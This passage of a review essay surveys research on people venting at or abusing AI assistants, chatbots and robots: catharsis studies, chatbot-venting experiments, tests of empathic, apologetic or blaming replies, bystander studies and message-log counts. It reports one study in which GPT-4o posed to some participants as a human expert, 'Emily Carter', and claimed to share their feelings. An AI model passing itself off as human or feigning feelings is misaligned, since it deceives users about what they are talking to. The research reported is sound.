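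They sorted the activities by their effect on arousal, meaning how physically worked up a person is, which shows in heart rate and breathing. They drew on Stanley Schachter and Jerome Singer's theory that an emotion consists of arousal plus the label a person puts on it. If the theory is right, calming the body should reduce anger, and raising the heart rate shouldn't help.

Calming activities such as meditation, breathing exercises and yoga had an average g of −0.63 (95% confidence interval −0.82 to −0.43). Activities that increase arousal had an average g of −0.02 (−0.13 to 0.09), so on average they made no noticeable difference, whether the outcome was anger, hostility or aggression. But individual results ranged widely, from −2.20 to 3.10, and the activities differed a good deal.

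| Activity | g | 95% interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jogging | 0.71 | 0.07 to 1.42 | 17 |
| Martial arts | −0.01 | −0.08 to 0.07 | 26 |
| Weight training | −0.04 | −0.16 to 0.08 | 15 |
| Walking | −0.07 | −0.45 to 0.30 | 10 |
| Punching or kicking an object | −0.13 | −0.30 to 0.03 | 7 |
| Aerobic exercise | −0.29 | −0.53 to −0.05 | 22 |
| Physical education classes | −0.30 | −0.49 to −0.12 | 13 |
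| Ball sports | −0.36 | −0.67 to −0.05 | 7 |

Jogging made people angrier and football made them less angry, which is hard to explain by arousal alone. Kjærvik and Bushman suggest the difference arises because jogging is monotonous and ball games are fun.

Very little of this evidence concerns hostile words. Kjærvik and Bushman searched for studies of screaming, yelling, writing, trolling and flaming, and their examples of aggressive activities include screaming into a pillow. But they give separate figures only for 14 physical activities, which account for 131 of the 146 results on raised arousal. They report no figure for insults. Even their category of aggressive activities (g = −0.03) probably consists largely of martial arts, where teachers tend to insist on discipline and respect.

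The typical study was also very unlike an outburst. Sessions of arousing activity averaged 38 minutes, and programmes averaged 17 weeks. Only 23 of the 146 results came from people whom the researchers had provoked beforehand, and people who aren't angry have little anger to reduce. The average g for those 23 results was −0.07, again indistinguishable from zero. Typing "useless piece of junk" takes a few seconds and may barely raise the pulse, so it isn't clear that the arousal theory applies.

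*Chilling Out Rather Than Blowing Off Steam Is a Better Way*, Kjærvik and Bushman's popular account of the review, republished by the International Society for Research on Aggression, states that venting "increased anger and aggression", which goes further than their results. The seven results on punching and kicking, if anything, lean slightly toward less anger. Students did get angrier after arousing activities (g = 0.33), but other people got a little less angry (−0.18), and laboratory studies gave worse results than studies in everyday settings. Bushman's 600 volunteers were students in a laboratory. He also contributed to the 1999, 2001 and 2024 work, so the case that venting backfires relies heavily on one researcher. The weaker claim that physical venting doesn't reliably reduce anger has much broader support and is enough to count against the hydraulic picture.

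The evidence for calming down instead also has limits. Among people researchers had provoked, calming activities had a g of only −0.22, and the interval just reached zero. The effect also came almost entirely from self-reports. When parents, teachers or others did the rating, g was −0.10, and the true effect could easily have been zero. Calming exercises delivered by a digital device still worked, with a g of −0.40, which is encouraging for designers of assistants.

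### Binning the insult, pinning the boss

Defenders of catharsis object that they never meant hitting a punching bag. *Psychological Self-Help*, an online book, argues that researchers have applied the word to almost any expression of emotion and then dismissed all of it, and that Freud would have seen Bushman's experiment differently. Some therapies still build on engaging with anger. *The effect of aggressive fantasizing on aggressive inclinations* (Twardawski, 2024) gives expressive writing as an example. The objection is fair for therapy, but it doesn't support shouting at a smart speaker, which is much closer to hitting a punching bag than to therapy.

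Some experimental evidence supports writing as a way to reduce anger, at least when people throw the page away. Kanaya and Kawai (2024), in *Anger is eliminated with the disposal of a paper*, had 50 Japanese students write short essays on social problems. The students then read a harsh evaluation, apparently from a doctoral student, which included "I cannot believe an educated person would think like this". They spent three minutes writing down what they thought about the feedback and why it had affected them. Half then crumpled the page and threw it in a bin, and the others put it in a folder on the desk.

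On a scale from 1 to 6, anger in the group that used the bin rose from 1.59 to 3.34 after the insult, then fell to 1.87. In the group that kept the page, it rose from 1.78 to 3.45 and fell only to 2.64. In a second experiment with 46 people, half fed the page into a shredder and half put it in a clear box of about the same size. Anger ended at 1.98 in the shredder group and 2.75 in the box group. Since both groups made nearly the same movement, Kanaya and Kawai conclude that the meaning of throwing the page away matters more than the action.

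These are large differences, with a d of 0.8 or more in each experiment, but the samples were small. Kanaya and Kawai also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit an effect and no effect. For the key comparison, of how anger changed over time in the two groups, they got 1.17 and 1.62, both within the range they treat as inconclusive (a third to 3). They excluded people who had guessed the study's purpose, but other participants could have sensed what throwing away a page of angry writing was supposed to do without being able to state the hypothesis.

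The venting was also very restrained. Kanaya and Kawai asked participants to analyse why they felt as they did, and they point out that writing in the heat of the moment can sustain or worsen anger. They didn't measure aggression. They expect the method to work on a phone, but no participant used one, so we can only guess whether deleting an angry chat has the same effect.

In *Righting a wrong* (2018), Liang, Brown and colleagues asked people to recall being mistreated by a boss, and let some of them spend a minute tormenting an online voodoo doll, labelled with the boss's initials, with pins, pliers and fire. The samples were 195 full-time workers and 150 business students, according to SHRM, an association for human-resources staff. Those who used the doll felt a greater sense of justice than those who did not.

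A person can feel that justice has been done without being less angry or treating the boss better afterwards. In a passage quoted in Improbable Research's *Retaliation on a voodoo doll (symbolizing an abusive supervisor) restores justice* (2018), Liang and colleagues nonetheless suggest that retaliation may benefit the whole organisation, because employees who feel fairly treated work better. A minute with a cartoon doll is weak evidence for such a broad claim. Fisher College of Business, at Ohio State University, declined to recommend the dolls until someone shows that they serve people better in the long run than alternatives such as forgiving the boss or learning from the experience.

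To the extent that the doll worked, it did so because it stood for the person who had done the wrong. A calendar assistant doesn't stand for anybody's boss. A user could ask a chatbot to play his boss and then tell it what he thinks, which would be a much more vivid version of the doll but would also give him more practice at saying those things.

### Telling a machine about it

People often deal with anger by telling someone what happened. *Improving counseling effectiveness with virtual counselors through nonverbal compassion* reviews research suggesting that this can reduce anger and help people see the episode more objectively, but that a listener who shows too little compassion may make the anger worse. People also hold back for fear of being judged or wearing the listener out, which is less of a concern with a machine.

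*AI as your ally* (Hu, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compared venting to a chatbot with writing in a journal. The 150 participants did both, a week apart and in varying order, so each person served as their own comparison. According to Singapore Management University, where the work took place, they were undergraduates who recalled a frustrating experience with another person. In one session they talked about it for ten minutes with My AI, Snapchat's chatbot, and in the other they typed their reflections into a Word document.

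Venting to the chatbot, My AI, reduced anger, frustration and fear more than venting in a Word document, but it did not make people feel more supported or less lonely. Hu and colleagues infer that people got some help from the chatbot without regarding it as social support. The design cannot show which part of the conversation helped. Because My AI replied to people, the benefit might have come from sympathy, advice or distraction as easily as from letting the anger out.

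Hu, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Emotional support through AI*, later reported a more favourable result on support. They randomly assigned 279 people to vent to an AI or to what the participants believed was a human. Both groups got similar replies from a chatbot, lightly edited in the supposedly human version. Stress and loneliness fell and perceived support rose by similar amounts in both groups. Some of the improvement could have come with time, because the experiment had no group that didn't vent.

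*Managing Anger* (Li and Shih, 2026) is the largest of these studies and the one most directly about anger. Li and Shih had 1,208 American workers write at least 80 words about something at work that had angered them, then discuss it with OpenAI's GPT-4o over at least five exchanges. They told some workers that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to a human expert called Emily Carter. In every conversation, the model encouraged the person to see the incident differently, for instance by considering that a rude colleague might have problems at home. Psychologists call this reappraisal. In half the conversations, the model also validated the person's feelings by naming them, treating them as legitimate and claiming to share them.

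Average anger fell from 5.31 to 4.10 on a seven-point scale. Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, it fell by 1.18 points with validation and 0.92 without, an effect size (d) of about 0.2. Validation therefore helped somewhat, but most of the drop occurred without it. Because Li and Shih had no group that simply waited, they cannot say how much of that drop came from reappraisal and how much came from the fading of anger that people had stirred up by writing about it.

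Anger also fell about 0.3 points further among people who thought the replies came from a human, Emily Carter, whereas Hu and colleagues (2026) found no such advantage. The two studies measured different things, so they could both be right. But Li and Shih excluded 87 people who had doubted that Emily was real, and had no equivalent reason to exclude anyone from the AI groups. If doubters tend to be harder to console, excluding them made the human groups' results look better. Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) argue that low expectations can give AI an advantage after a minor upset, because people don't expect it to feel anything and so experience its support in a way that benefits their well-being.

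All these conversations were short. Psychologists call it "co-rumination" when friends go over the same grievance together, each sympathetic reply prompting another round, and they associate it with worse outcomes even though it feels supportive. A chatbot that validates every complaint for as long as the user continues could make this pattern easy to sustain. Li and Shih's model had instructions to offer people another way of seeing the incident, which a merely agreeable chatbot might never do.

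### Venting to a machine and venting at it

The experiments with chatbots and those with punching bags tested different behaviour, though their results on venting seem to conflict. Someone who types "My manager humiliated me in front of everyone" is venting to the chatbot, while someone who types "You're useless" is venting at it. A person can vent to a listener without feeling hostile toward them, and any benefit may come largely from the listener's reply.

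| Work | Whom or what people vented to or at | Had the target caused the anger? | Did they use hostile words on the target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bushman | At a punching bag | No, though some pictured the person who had | No |
| Bushman, Baumeister and Stack | At a punching bag | No | No |
| Kjærvik and Bushman | Mostly neither, since most people were exercising | Seldom any target | No separate result |
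| Bresin and Gordon, in GoodTherapy's account | At a person | For some volunteers | Yes |
| Liang and colleagues | At a doll | No, but it represented the boss who had | No, they used pins and pliers |
| Kanaya and Kawai | Neither, since they wrote privately | No target | No |
| Hu and colleagues, 2025 | To a chatbot | No | Not part of the task |
| Hu and colleagues, 2026 | To a chatbot or a supposed human | No | Not part of the task |
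| Li and Shih | To a chatbot or a supposed human | No | Not part of the task |

None of these experiments was designed to test what happens when people insult a machine. A company can't use the chatbot experiments to defend an endlessly patient assistant, because the participants' anger was about other people. Critics of such an assistant need more than the punching-bag experiments, because insults are verbal and the assistant is often what caused the anger.

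That difference could matter for the woman with the lost interview. Bushman reports that Russell Geen and Michael Quanty, who reviewed the research on catharsis in 1977, concluded that venting can reduce physiological arousal when people direct it at whoever provoked them and don't expect retaliation. Venting at a substitute doesn't have this effect. An assistant that has just deleted an interview and will only apologise meets both conditions. Bresin and Gordon's volunteers also attacked the source of their anger in words and felt better afterwards, and she might well feel better too.

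Geen and Quanty also concluded that venting doesn't reduce later aggression and may increase it, so her relief would be no reason to expect a more polite message next time. A man who comes home from a row with his manager and shouts at his smart speaker may not even feel relief, because the speaker is a substitute for the manager. On this evidence, he would do better to tell the speaker about the row than to shout at it.

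In practice, people mix insults with talk about what is worrying them. A user might write, "I've got an interview on Thursday, I've barely slept, and you've deleted it, you moron." An assistant that replies only to the insult will miss most of what she has told it. An empathic reply about the interview lets her keep talking about the worry and drop the attack, and the experiments by Hu and colleagues and by Li and Shih give some reason to think that doing so would leave her calmer.

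## Laboratory experiments on how machines answer abuse

Hyojin Chin and colleagues tested an empathic answer to abuse in a 2020 experiment with 98 people and three voice agents. They assigned each person one type of abuse (insults, threats or swearing) to use on all three agents in turn. One agent avoided the abuse, another responded with empathy and the third counterattacked. After each conversation, people rated how guilty, ashamed and angry they felt. Chin and colleagues measured guilt and shame because earlier research had found that these emotions restrain aggression.

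People felt less angry and more guilty with the empathic agent than with the others, and they judged it the most capable. They rated the avoidant agent the least appropriate and least capable, and gave the counterattacking one mixed ratings. The agents' style of reply also affected people's emotions in a text version of the experiment. The type of abuse affected only shame, and only when people spoke aloud. Because the big commercial assistants mostly gave avoidant replies to abuse at the time, Chin and colleagues concluded that they were handling it badly.

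Winkle, Jackson and colleagues point out in *Norm-Breaking Responses to Sexist Abuse* that the empathic agent almost always apologised as well as sympathising, for instance by saying that it felt terrible or had "messed up". An agent that apologises without objecting is absorbing the abuse, so the experiment showed that one way of absorbing abuse left people feeling guiltier than sidestepping it or retaliating did. Because none of the three styles was a calm request to stop, the experiment can't show whether sympathy works better than setting a boundary.

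Chin and Yi (2022), in *Voices that Care Differently*, varied the kind of empathy an agent showed, again with 98 participants. Other-oriented empathy attends to what the other person feels, while self-oriented empathy draws on how one would feel oneself. The other-oriented agent got the most positive responses overall, though about a third of participants preferred the self-oriented one. Chin and Yi also varied the agent's facial expressions, but the kind of empathy mattered whichever expression people saw. Participants cared more about the agent's words and voice than about its face.

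### Guilt on instruction

None of these people had chosen to abuse anything. Cercas Curry and Rieser raised this objection to the text experiment, and mentioned that another team's pilot with a similar set-up had produced unnatural conversations. Instructing people to be abusive is a particular problem when studying guilt. Most people told to swear at a courteous voice will feel bad about it, and an apology from the voice will probably make them feel worse. Someone who regularly harasses an assistant for fun evidently doesn't feel bad enough to stop, and may enjoy the apology.

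The anger ratings are hard to apply to frustrated users. The participants swore because the experimenters told them to, whereas the woman whose assistant deleted her job interview is angry about a real loss. An agent that irritates a calm volunteer less than the other agents do won't necessarily calm her down. The participants also met all three agents one after another, which made the differences easy to notice, and some may have guessed which agent the researchers expected them to feel guilty about.

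The researchers also used guilt only as a stand-in for abuse, the behavior they wanted to change. Chin and Yi warn that badly handled abuse may be reinforced and transferred to real life, but feelings reported after a conversation can't show whether either happens. Guilt doesn't reliably make people reconsider, either. In *Polite But Boring?* (2026), a chatbot challenged people's choices, such as one participant's decision not to vote. Guilt made some people uncomfortable instead of leading them to reflect. Others called the chatbot "snarky" or "rude", or complained that it wasn't doing what they had asked. These people hadn't abused the chatbot, and abusive users might well react worse.

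### Saying please or going without

*If You Ask Nicely* (Lange, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2018) measured what people said instead of how they felt. Twenty adults used a fictional speech assistant called Eliza, which rejected impolite requests. Most accepted the demand for politeness, and participants said "please" significantly more often. Afterwards, though, many denied that Eliza was entitled to politeness and criticised its attitude or its refusal to help. *Excuse Me, Robot* (2020) summarises the outcome as people saying "please" more but liking the assistant less, and suggests that they complied mainly to avoid the annoyance of another rebuke.

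In terms of operant learning, Eliza reversed the usual incentive by helping only when people asked politely, and people adapted. But they seem to have learned how to operate Eliza without accepting that they owed it manners. Habits learned this way often fade once the penalty is removed, and people who say "please" only because Eliza requires it have little reason to say it to another assistant, and even less to a waiter. The experiment was also very small and concerned curtness. A person who merely forgot to say "please" can easily add it, but someone who is already shouting may respond to the same demand by shouting louder.

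Amazon considered a similar rule for Alexa after public concern about how children spoke to it. According to *Excuse Me, Robot*, the company first developed a mode that required "please" in every request. After hearing that this would probably backfire, it switched to praising users who said "please" and "thank you". Praise rewards courtesy without denying anyone help, but it doesn't address insults from users who never say "please".

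How a machine phrases its objection affects how people judge it. Jackson, Williams and Smith (2020) cite earlier research in which a refusal out of proportion to the offence made a robot seem too harsh and less likeable. Mott, Smith and colleagues, in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, showed 200 people videos of a robot responding to improper requests, ranging from playing a prank on an absent teammate to tampering with the codes for their pay. Direct, formal refusals did better than hints, jokes and appeals to friendship, which participants found uncanny or irritating. This result supported an earlier laboratory study with only 31 students. If it also holds for insults, "Please don't call me names" should be more acceptable than "Somebody got out of bed on the wrong side".

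The machine's apparent gender may also matter. Winkle and colleagues report that Jackson and colleagues found people more accepting of a male robot rejecting a command than of a female-presenting robot doing so. People could therefore judge a female-sounding assistant more harshly for setting the same boundary.

### Apologies, blame and plain help

Spontaneous swearing at software is harder to study, because researchers have to provoke people without telling them to be rude. For *You are an Idiot!* (2020), Brendel, Greve and colleagues asked 169 people, nearly all in Germany, to book a tyre change through a chatbot. The chatbot first offered a slot at 11 p.m. on a Sunday more than a year away. When the user declined and proposed another time, it rejected that too before offering a sensible appointment.

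All participants faced the same obstacles, but the chatbot handled them in one of three ways, chosen at random. Brendel and colleagues based these on the roles of helper, victim and persecutor in a model of abusive relationships.

| | Helper | Victim | Persecutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the user declined the absurd date | Asked politely for another | Said it was "terribly sorry" and asked for another | Blamed the user for declining and demanded another |
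| Number of users | 54 | 59 | 56 |
| Users who became abusive | 0% | 17% | 38% |
| Average frustration afterwards | 3.81 | 3.72 | 4.15 |
| Average satisfaction with the service | 4.52 | 4.83 | 3.17 |

Nobody abused the polite helper, about ten people abused the apologetic chatbot, and 21 abused the one that blamed them. The paper reports every difference between the groups as highly significant, but these counts are weaker evidence of a difference between apology and blame. If apologizing and blaming had the same effect, a gap that large would still occur about one time in 50.

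The tyre experiment is the most direct experimental evidence that a submissive machine draws more abuse than a plainly helpful one. It also supports the idea that apologies caused some of the hostility that Zeng and colleagues found tended to follow them in real conversations, because every user in the experiment met the same failure and the apologies were assigned at random.

The apologetic chatbot also scored slightly higher on satisfaction than the helper, but the difference was not reliable. A company that judged its assistant only by customer surveys would have had no reason to drop the apologies.

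Frustration didn't differ reliably between the groups, which is some evidence against the idea that abuse simply reflects how frustrated people are. But the blamed users may have been more frustrated at first and relieved it by swearing before the survey, as the catharsis theory would predict. The experiment can't rule that out, because people rated their frustration only at the end.

One of the researchers classified the messages using a broad definition of abuse that included sarcasm, irony and deliberate capital letters as well as insults, so "Lovely, I'll drive on summer tyres until then" might have qualified. The researchers recruited participants through social media and personal contacts, and no real appointment was at stake. The chatbot's manner was set before anyone became abusive, so the results concern what provokes a first insult. An apology after an insult could have a different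 effect.

These results don't necessarily contradict Chin and colleagues' findings. An apology could make someone who was told to swear feel guilty, and make someone else feel free to be sarcastic. But the tyre customers' situation is much more like that of the woman with the lost interview, because the machine had failed them and they chose how to react. The experiment suggests that an assistant that works on restoring her interview would be better for her than one that keeps apologising.

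*Revisiting the DARPA Communicator Data using Conversation Analysis* (2023) offers another explanation for why users become abusive. In ordinary conversation, someone who does something odd is expected to explain it, and others may punish them if they don't. On this view, users swear at a machine more because it doesn't explain its strange behaviour than because of the error itself. The tyre experiment gives this little support. The helper's recorded reply asked for another date without explaining the absurd one, and its users stayed civil. The apologetic chatbot admitted that it still made many mistakes, yet some of its users were abusive. Real explanations might work better, but neither chatbot offered one.

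### Humanlike design as a double-edged sword

In *The Paradoxical Role of Humanness in Aggression Toward Conversational Agents*, Brendel, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2023) tested whether a humanlike design makes people more or less aggressive toward a chatbot. Their tyre chatbot had a man's name, a photograph and a typing delay, which designers often add to make software seem friendlier. In the first experiment, 175 people used either a humanlike or a non-humanlike agent, both error-free, and the researchers saw no increase in frustration or aggression. In the second, 201 people used agents that made a series of errors, and frustration with the errors drove aggression.

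The paradox in the title is that seeming human made matters both worse and better when the agent failed. It directly increased people's frustration. A likely reason, which the 2020 paper also discusses, is that a human name and manner raise expectations that the software then disappoints. But people who found the agent more humanlike were also more satisfied with the service, and satisfaction reduced frustration. The overall effect depends on the balance:

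change in frustration = direct effect + (effect on satisfaction × effect of satisfaction on frustration)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that making an agent more humanlike directly raises users' frustration by 0.5 points and also raises their satisfaction by one point. If each point of satisfaction reduces frustration by 0.4 points, users end up 0.1 points more frustrated. If it reduces frustration by 0.6 points, they end up 0.1 points less frustrated. The same design could therefore raise users' frustration in one product and lower it in another.

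Frustrated users were less likely to use highly offensive words with an agent that seemed more human. Companies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same avatar depending on whether they count every rude message or only the most offensive ones.

The individual steps are less certain than the comparison between the agents. Researchers can randomly assign people to a humanlike agent, but they can't assign them to perceive it as human or to be satisfied with it, so these links are associations. Ratings of humanness can also reflect how much people like the agent. In the 2020 experiment, the humanness score came from questions about whether the chatbot seemed competent, polite and appealing, and the chatbot that blamed its users scored lowest.

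Riquel, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *F*** You!*, reported that highly impulsive users in particular tended to insult the agent severely when it made an error. Their experiment, like the one in the 2023 paper, had 201 participants and two versions of an agent, so the two papers probably describe the same data and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. In both papers, frustration turned into aggression more readily in some people than in others.

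Impulsivity complicates the argument about reinforcement. A person who swears before thinking may not have learned to do so from the machine's replies, and changing those replies might do little for them. Impulsive people presumably also snap at colleagues more often, so impulsivity could explain a link between abusing machines and snapping at colleagues even if neither causes the other.

Brendel advises developers to think carefully before giving software a gender, an age or a particular name (TU Dresden, 2024). The experiments also suggest making sure that the software works. Users had little reason to swear at agents that worked, so the question of how human those agents should seem hardly arose.

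### Hurting a robot on request

Bartneck and Hu (2008), in *Exploring the abuse of robots*, studied physical abuse. They repeated one of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot in place of the human learner. Twenty students and employees of a Dutch university taught the robot pairs of words and gave it an electric shock after each mistake, adding 15 volts each time. The robot shook its arms and protested more and more, with lines such as "Please, please stop". If participants wanted to stop, the experimenter urged them to continue.

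All 20 participants gave the robot the maximum shock of 450 volts. In Milgram's version, 40% of people gave the maximum to someone they thought was human, and the average final shock was 315 volts. The participants showed compassion for the robot, but they kept following the experimenter's urging despite its pleas. This suggests that pleading does little to protect a machine. But because everyone reached the maximum, the experiment couldn't show how much further people would have gone or what might have held them back.

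Bartneck and Hu then gave 25 students a hammer and told them to "kill" a small crawling robot that followed a torch beam. The robot followed the light well for some students, but for others the researchers had adjusted a sensor so that it struggled. The clumsy robot received about three times as many blows as the capable one.

That seems to match the finding that errors provoke aggression, but other explanations are possible. Students may have thought the capable robot was more expensive. They may also have tried to kill it with a single hard blow to spare it, since the number of blows was unrelated to the number of pieces the robot broke into. Bartneck and Hu treat the result as only an indication, partly because a faulty camera lost most of the sound, so they couldn't measure how long people hesitated.

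The orders given to participants complicate these results even more than they do in Chin and colleagues' experiment. A student who smashes a robot because a scientist says the study requires it may be showing obedience more than any wish to abuse it. Several were plainly unhappy about it, and one said, "The robot is innocent". The experiments show that people will set aside their sympathy for a machine when someone in authority asks them to, but not who would smash one unprompted.

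### What witnesses do

When someone abuses a smart speaker at home or a robot in a shop, bystanders may learn from its reply what is acceptable. Tan, Vázquez and colleagues (2018) studied such bystanders in *Inducing Bystander Interventions During Robot Abuse with Social Mechanisms*. Each of 48 participants learned some Braille alongside a man who was secretly working for the researchers. Whenever he got an answer wrong, he abused Cozmo, a palm-sized toy robot. He first told it to "stop looking", then called it a "stupid toy" and finally knocked it over. The robot either did not respond, acted sad and then angry, or looked sad and shut down for 15 seconds.

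Almost everyone helped the robot, and nobody told the man outright to stop. Forty-five people set it upright, though seven of them waited until he had left the room. Twenty-seven made some discouraging remark, such as asking why he was angry. One person who didn't intervene said, "How someone treats an object is their own business." Others didn't want to correct a stranger.

Many participants helped because they felt sorry for the robot or thought the treatment was wrong, but others wanted the task to go smoothly, feared having to pay for repairs or liked things tidy. Setting the robot back on its wheels is therefore weak evidence of a norm against abusing robots. The clearest norm is a reluctance to confront other adults about how they treat an object.

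The robot's response affected how witnesses saw the scene more than whether they intervened. On a seven-point scale, they rated the verbal mistreatment at 6.63 when the robot shut down and 5.06 when it ignored the man. The shutdown also distressed them more than the emotional display did, but it didn't make them reliably more likely to intervene. The emotional display was no more effective than ignoring the man. Tan and colleagues suggest that an angry robot may have seemed able to look after itself, and some participants found its noises annoying.

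Other research finds more value in a machine that shows emotion. heise online's *Study* describes work by Wieringa and colleagues in which people held back and felt compassion when a mistreated robot displayed feelings. Wieringa worries that companies could exploit this compassion to make money, and thinks governments should regulate whether and when machines may fake emotions. A calm objection avoids this problem because it doesn't involve faking hurt.

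In a later experiment at Yale University, three Cozmo robots worked with a participant and a planted abuser. IEEE Spectrum's *Can Robots Keep Humans from Abusing Other Robots?* reports that when the abuser mistreated one robot, the other two either did nothing or turned towards it and looked sad. People intervened more often when the robots looked sad, though they didn't report more empathy or see the treatment as more abusive. In the sessions where the robots looked sad, a researcher also remarked that they "looked sad for him", which may account for some of the extra interventions.

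The Yale team suggests, as one explanation, that participants took the silent robots' lack of reaction as the group's norm and kept quiet themselves. If that's right, a smart speaker that carries on cheerfully after an insult could discourage the rest of the family from objecting. The team also considered unconscious empathy and a feeling that the abuser no longer belonged to the group, but the experiment couldn't separate these explanations.

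Winkle and colleagues showed 225 people at universities in Sweden, the United States and Japan a video in which a young man tells a female-presenting robot to shut up because girls belong in the kitchen. The robot either said "I won't respond to that" (Siri's reply to insults in 2020), argued that mixed teams build better robots, or called him an idiot. Viewers found the robot more credible when it gave a reason than when it declined to respond (a Bayes factor of 7.9). The researchers also write in their discussion that giving a reason did better than insulting him back, but their data on that comparison were inconclusive. No reply noticeably changed viewers' opinions about women in computing.

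Winkle and colleagues also had viewers choose between four general styles of response. The most popular was empathy without an apology, and support for apologising varied by country.

| Country | Empathy without an apology (women / men) | Empathy with an apology (women / men) |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 70% / 55% | 0% / 10% |
| United States | 82% / 63% | 0% / 8% |
| Japan | 57% / 43% | 24% / 29% |

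In Sweden and the United States, hardly anybody wanted the kind of reply that had made Chin and colleagues' participants feel guiltiest. The most popular reply didn't set a boundary. Its sample wording began "I understand why you might feel that way", an odd reply to a man who has just said that girls belong in the kitchen. The survey left out the reasoned reply, so it can't show whether viewers would have preferred it. It also didn't offer an assistant that objects and carries on with the task, which Guey and colleagues found some language models already do.

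Witnesses' preferences also depend on their age and on what the abuser said. In Cercas Curry and Rieser's workplace ratings, evasive answers ranked first of twelve styles after sexual demands but seventh after sexualised insults, where telling the user off ranked third. Raters aged 45 and over ranked jokes last, while those aged 25 to 34 ranked them second. Any single style will therefore seem wrong to some listeners.

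The robot's body also affects how people react to seeing it abused. In *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, 201 people each watched a video of someone abusing one of three robots. Viewers' anger averaged 3.04 for the spider-like robot, 4.19 for the two-legged one and 4.12 for the one meant to look most human. Their guilt, which the researchers interpret as discomfort at watching passively, was also lowest for the spider-like robot.

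The paper calls these feelings protective responses, but viewers had no chance to intervene. The three videos also showed different kinds of abuse, from breaking the spider's legs one by one to shoving and taunting the most humanlike robot, which the paper elsewhere describes as four-legged and animal-like. Any of these differences could have affected the ratings. Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes a study in which viewers became physically agitated at a robot's mistreatment, but brain scans of 14 people suggested more concern for an abused human than for an abused robot. Onlookers may feel even less for a text assistant because it has no body.

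Witnesses can also join in the abuse. In a pilot for the Yale experiment, the robot accidentally destroyed a structure that the participant and the planted abuser had built. One participant watched the abuser mistreat the robot and then mildly mistreated it too. The researchers reprogrammed the robot to make smaller mistakes.

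## Records of abuse in real conversations

In logs of real conversations, people swear at machines without an experimenter telling them to or planting a fault to annoy them. Logs therefore avoid the main weakness of the laboratory experiments. But researchers usually don't know who the users were, what mood they were in or whether they came back the next day.

### Counting messages and counting people

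Zeng and colleagues studied 777,453 English conversations held between April and August 2023. At least one of their two detectors flagged 4.96% of users' messages, but that figure includes everything the moderation labels picked up, such as a civil request for an erotic story. They estimate that users mistreated the assistant in 0.90% of messages. For this estimate, they excluded messages that the labels flagged only as sexual, violent or about self-harm. They then used a language model to classify samples of the remaining flagged messages, and multiplied the count in each part of this set by the share of its sample classified as genuine mistreatment.

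| Flagged by | Messages | Share judged genuine | Estimated mistreatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list only | 28,515 | 39.5% | 11,263 |
| Harassment or hate labels only | 13,244 | 8.1% | 1,073 |
| Both | 3,240 | 35.0% | 1,134 |
| Total | 44,999 | | 13,470 |

The total is 0.90% of the 1,498,473 messages that users sent.

Insults and threats are much rarer than that. Jailbreaks and sexual solicitation make up about half of the genuine cases in the audited sample and an even larger share of the total, at 0.35% and 0.32% of all messages. Swearing, insults and threats together come to about 0.13%, or roughly one message in 800, when each category's flag rate is multiplied by the share of its flagged messages that were genuine. This estimate is rough because it rests on fewer than 80 judged messages of each kind.

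One of the researchers read 29 messages that neither detector had flagged and found four cases of mistreatment, all of them solicitation or pressure in role-play rather than plain insults. Many of these users were testing what they could make the chatbots do, so people planning a holiday or fixing a spreadsheet may behave quite differently.

Searchable, a marketing-software firm, published a figure in November 2026 that sounds far higher. According to NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026), the firm found that 33% of American chatbot users had sworn at or insulted ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude in the past year. Searchable counted people while Zeng and colleagues counted messages, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Someone who sends 2,000 civil messages and one insult adds almost nothing to the share of abusive messages but still counts as a user who has insulted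 a chatbot.

If every message had the same chance p of being abusive, the share of people who had been abusive at least once after n messages would be:

share of people = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each message had a 0.90% chance of being abusive, a third of users would have mistreated an assistant after about 45 messages. At 0.13%, it would take about 310 messages, which is fewer than one a day for a year. These figures assume that the chance is the same for every user, which is certainly wrong, since some people swear in every session and others never do. The more the abuse is concentrated in a few people, the more messages it takes to reach a third. Still, many people can abuse chatbots occasionally while nearly all messages stay civil.

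Searchable also counted 19.1 derogatory words in every 10,000 that Americans sent, which is harder to reconcile with the 2023 data. If messages averaged 20 words (an invented figure), that would be one derogatory word in every 26 messages, about 30 times the rate of swearing, insults and threats in the 2023 conversations. People may be ruder to assistants they rely on at work than to models they are trying out. The count may also include swearing that users did not aim at the chatbot.

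The press coverage leaves Searchable's method unclear. According to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026), the firm analysed eight million messages that users exchanged with the systems "voluntarily" from September 2025 to September 2026. This might mean that people donated their chat logs, and people who do that are unlikely to be typical. 葉's *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為* (2026) describes the messages as anonymous, but the firm broke its results down by sex, age and state, so it must have known or inferred something about the users. None of these three news reports explains how the firm chose those users, how many there were or how it recognised an insult.

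The firm also benefits from the attention. It ranked states and cities by rudeness, with Nevada and Las Vegas at the top, which gives local media a reason to cover the study. The comments in 24 Канал come from the firm's head of content and its digital PR lead. The figure of a third is still not implausible given the arithmetic above, but it is much weaker evidence than the 2023 analysis, whose word lists and error rates anyone can inspect.

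A third way to measure abuse is to count the conversations that contain it. Li, Soylu and Manning (2021) report in *Large-Scale Quantitative Evaluation of Dialogue Agents’ Response Strategies against Offensive Users* that more than 10% of conversations with a voice chatbot on Alexa contained some offensive language. In the 2023 text conversations, the two detectors flagged at least one message in 6.82% of conversations, before any correction. More than half of the offensive remarks to the voice chatbot were sexual. Li and colleagues think this may be because Alexa's default voice is female.

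### What sets people off

The rate of abuse varied widely between models in the 2023 data. Users' messages were labeled as harassment or hate in 0.54% of conversations with Anthropic's first Claude model and in 7.21% of those with fastchat-t5-3b, a small open model. Bad answers may have provoked the abuse.

Zeng and colleagues looked separately at the first message of each conversation, which the user writes before the model has said anything. Rates of harassment in first messages ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% across models, but in messages that followed a reply, they ranged only from 0.34% to 2.26%. Most of the difference between models therefore comes from who uses them and what those people want, rather than from how the models behave. Models with few restrictions attract people looking for explicit material, and some of these people write harassing messages from the start.

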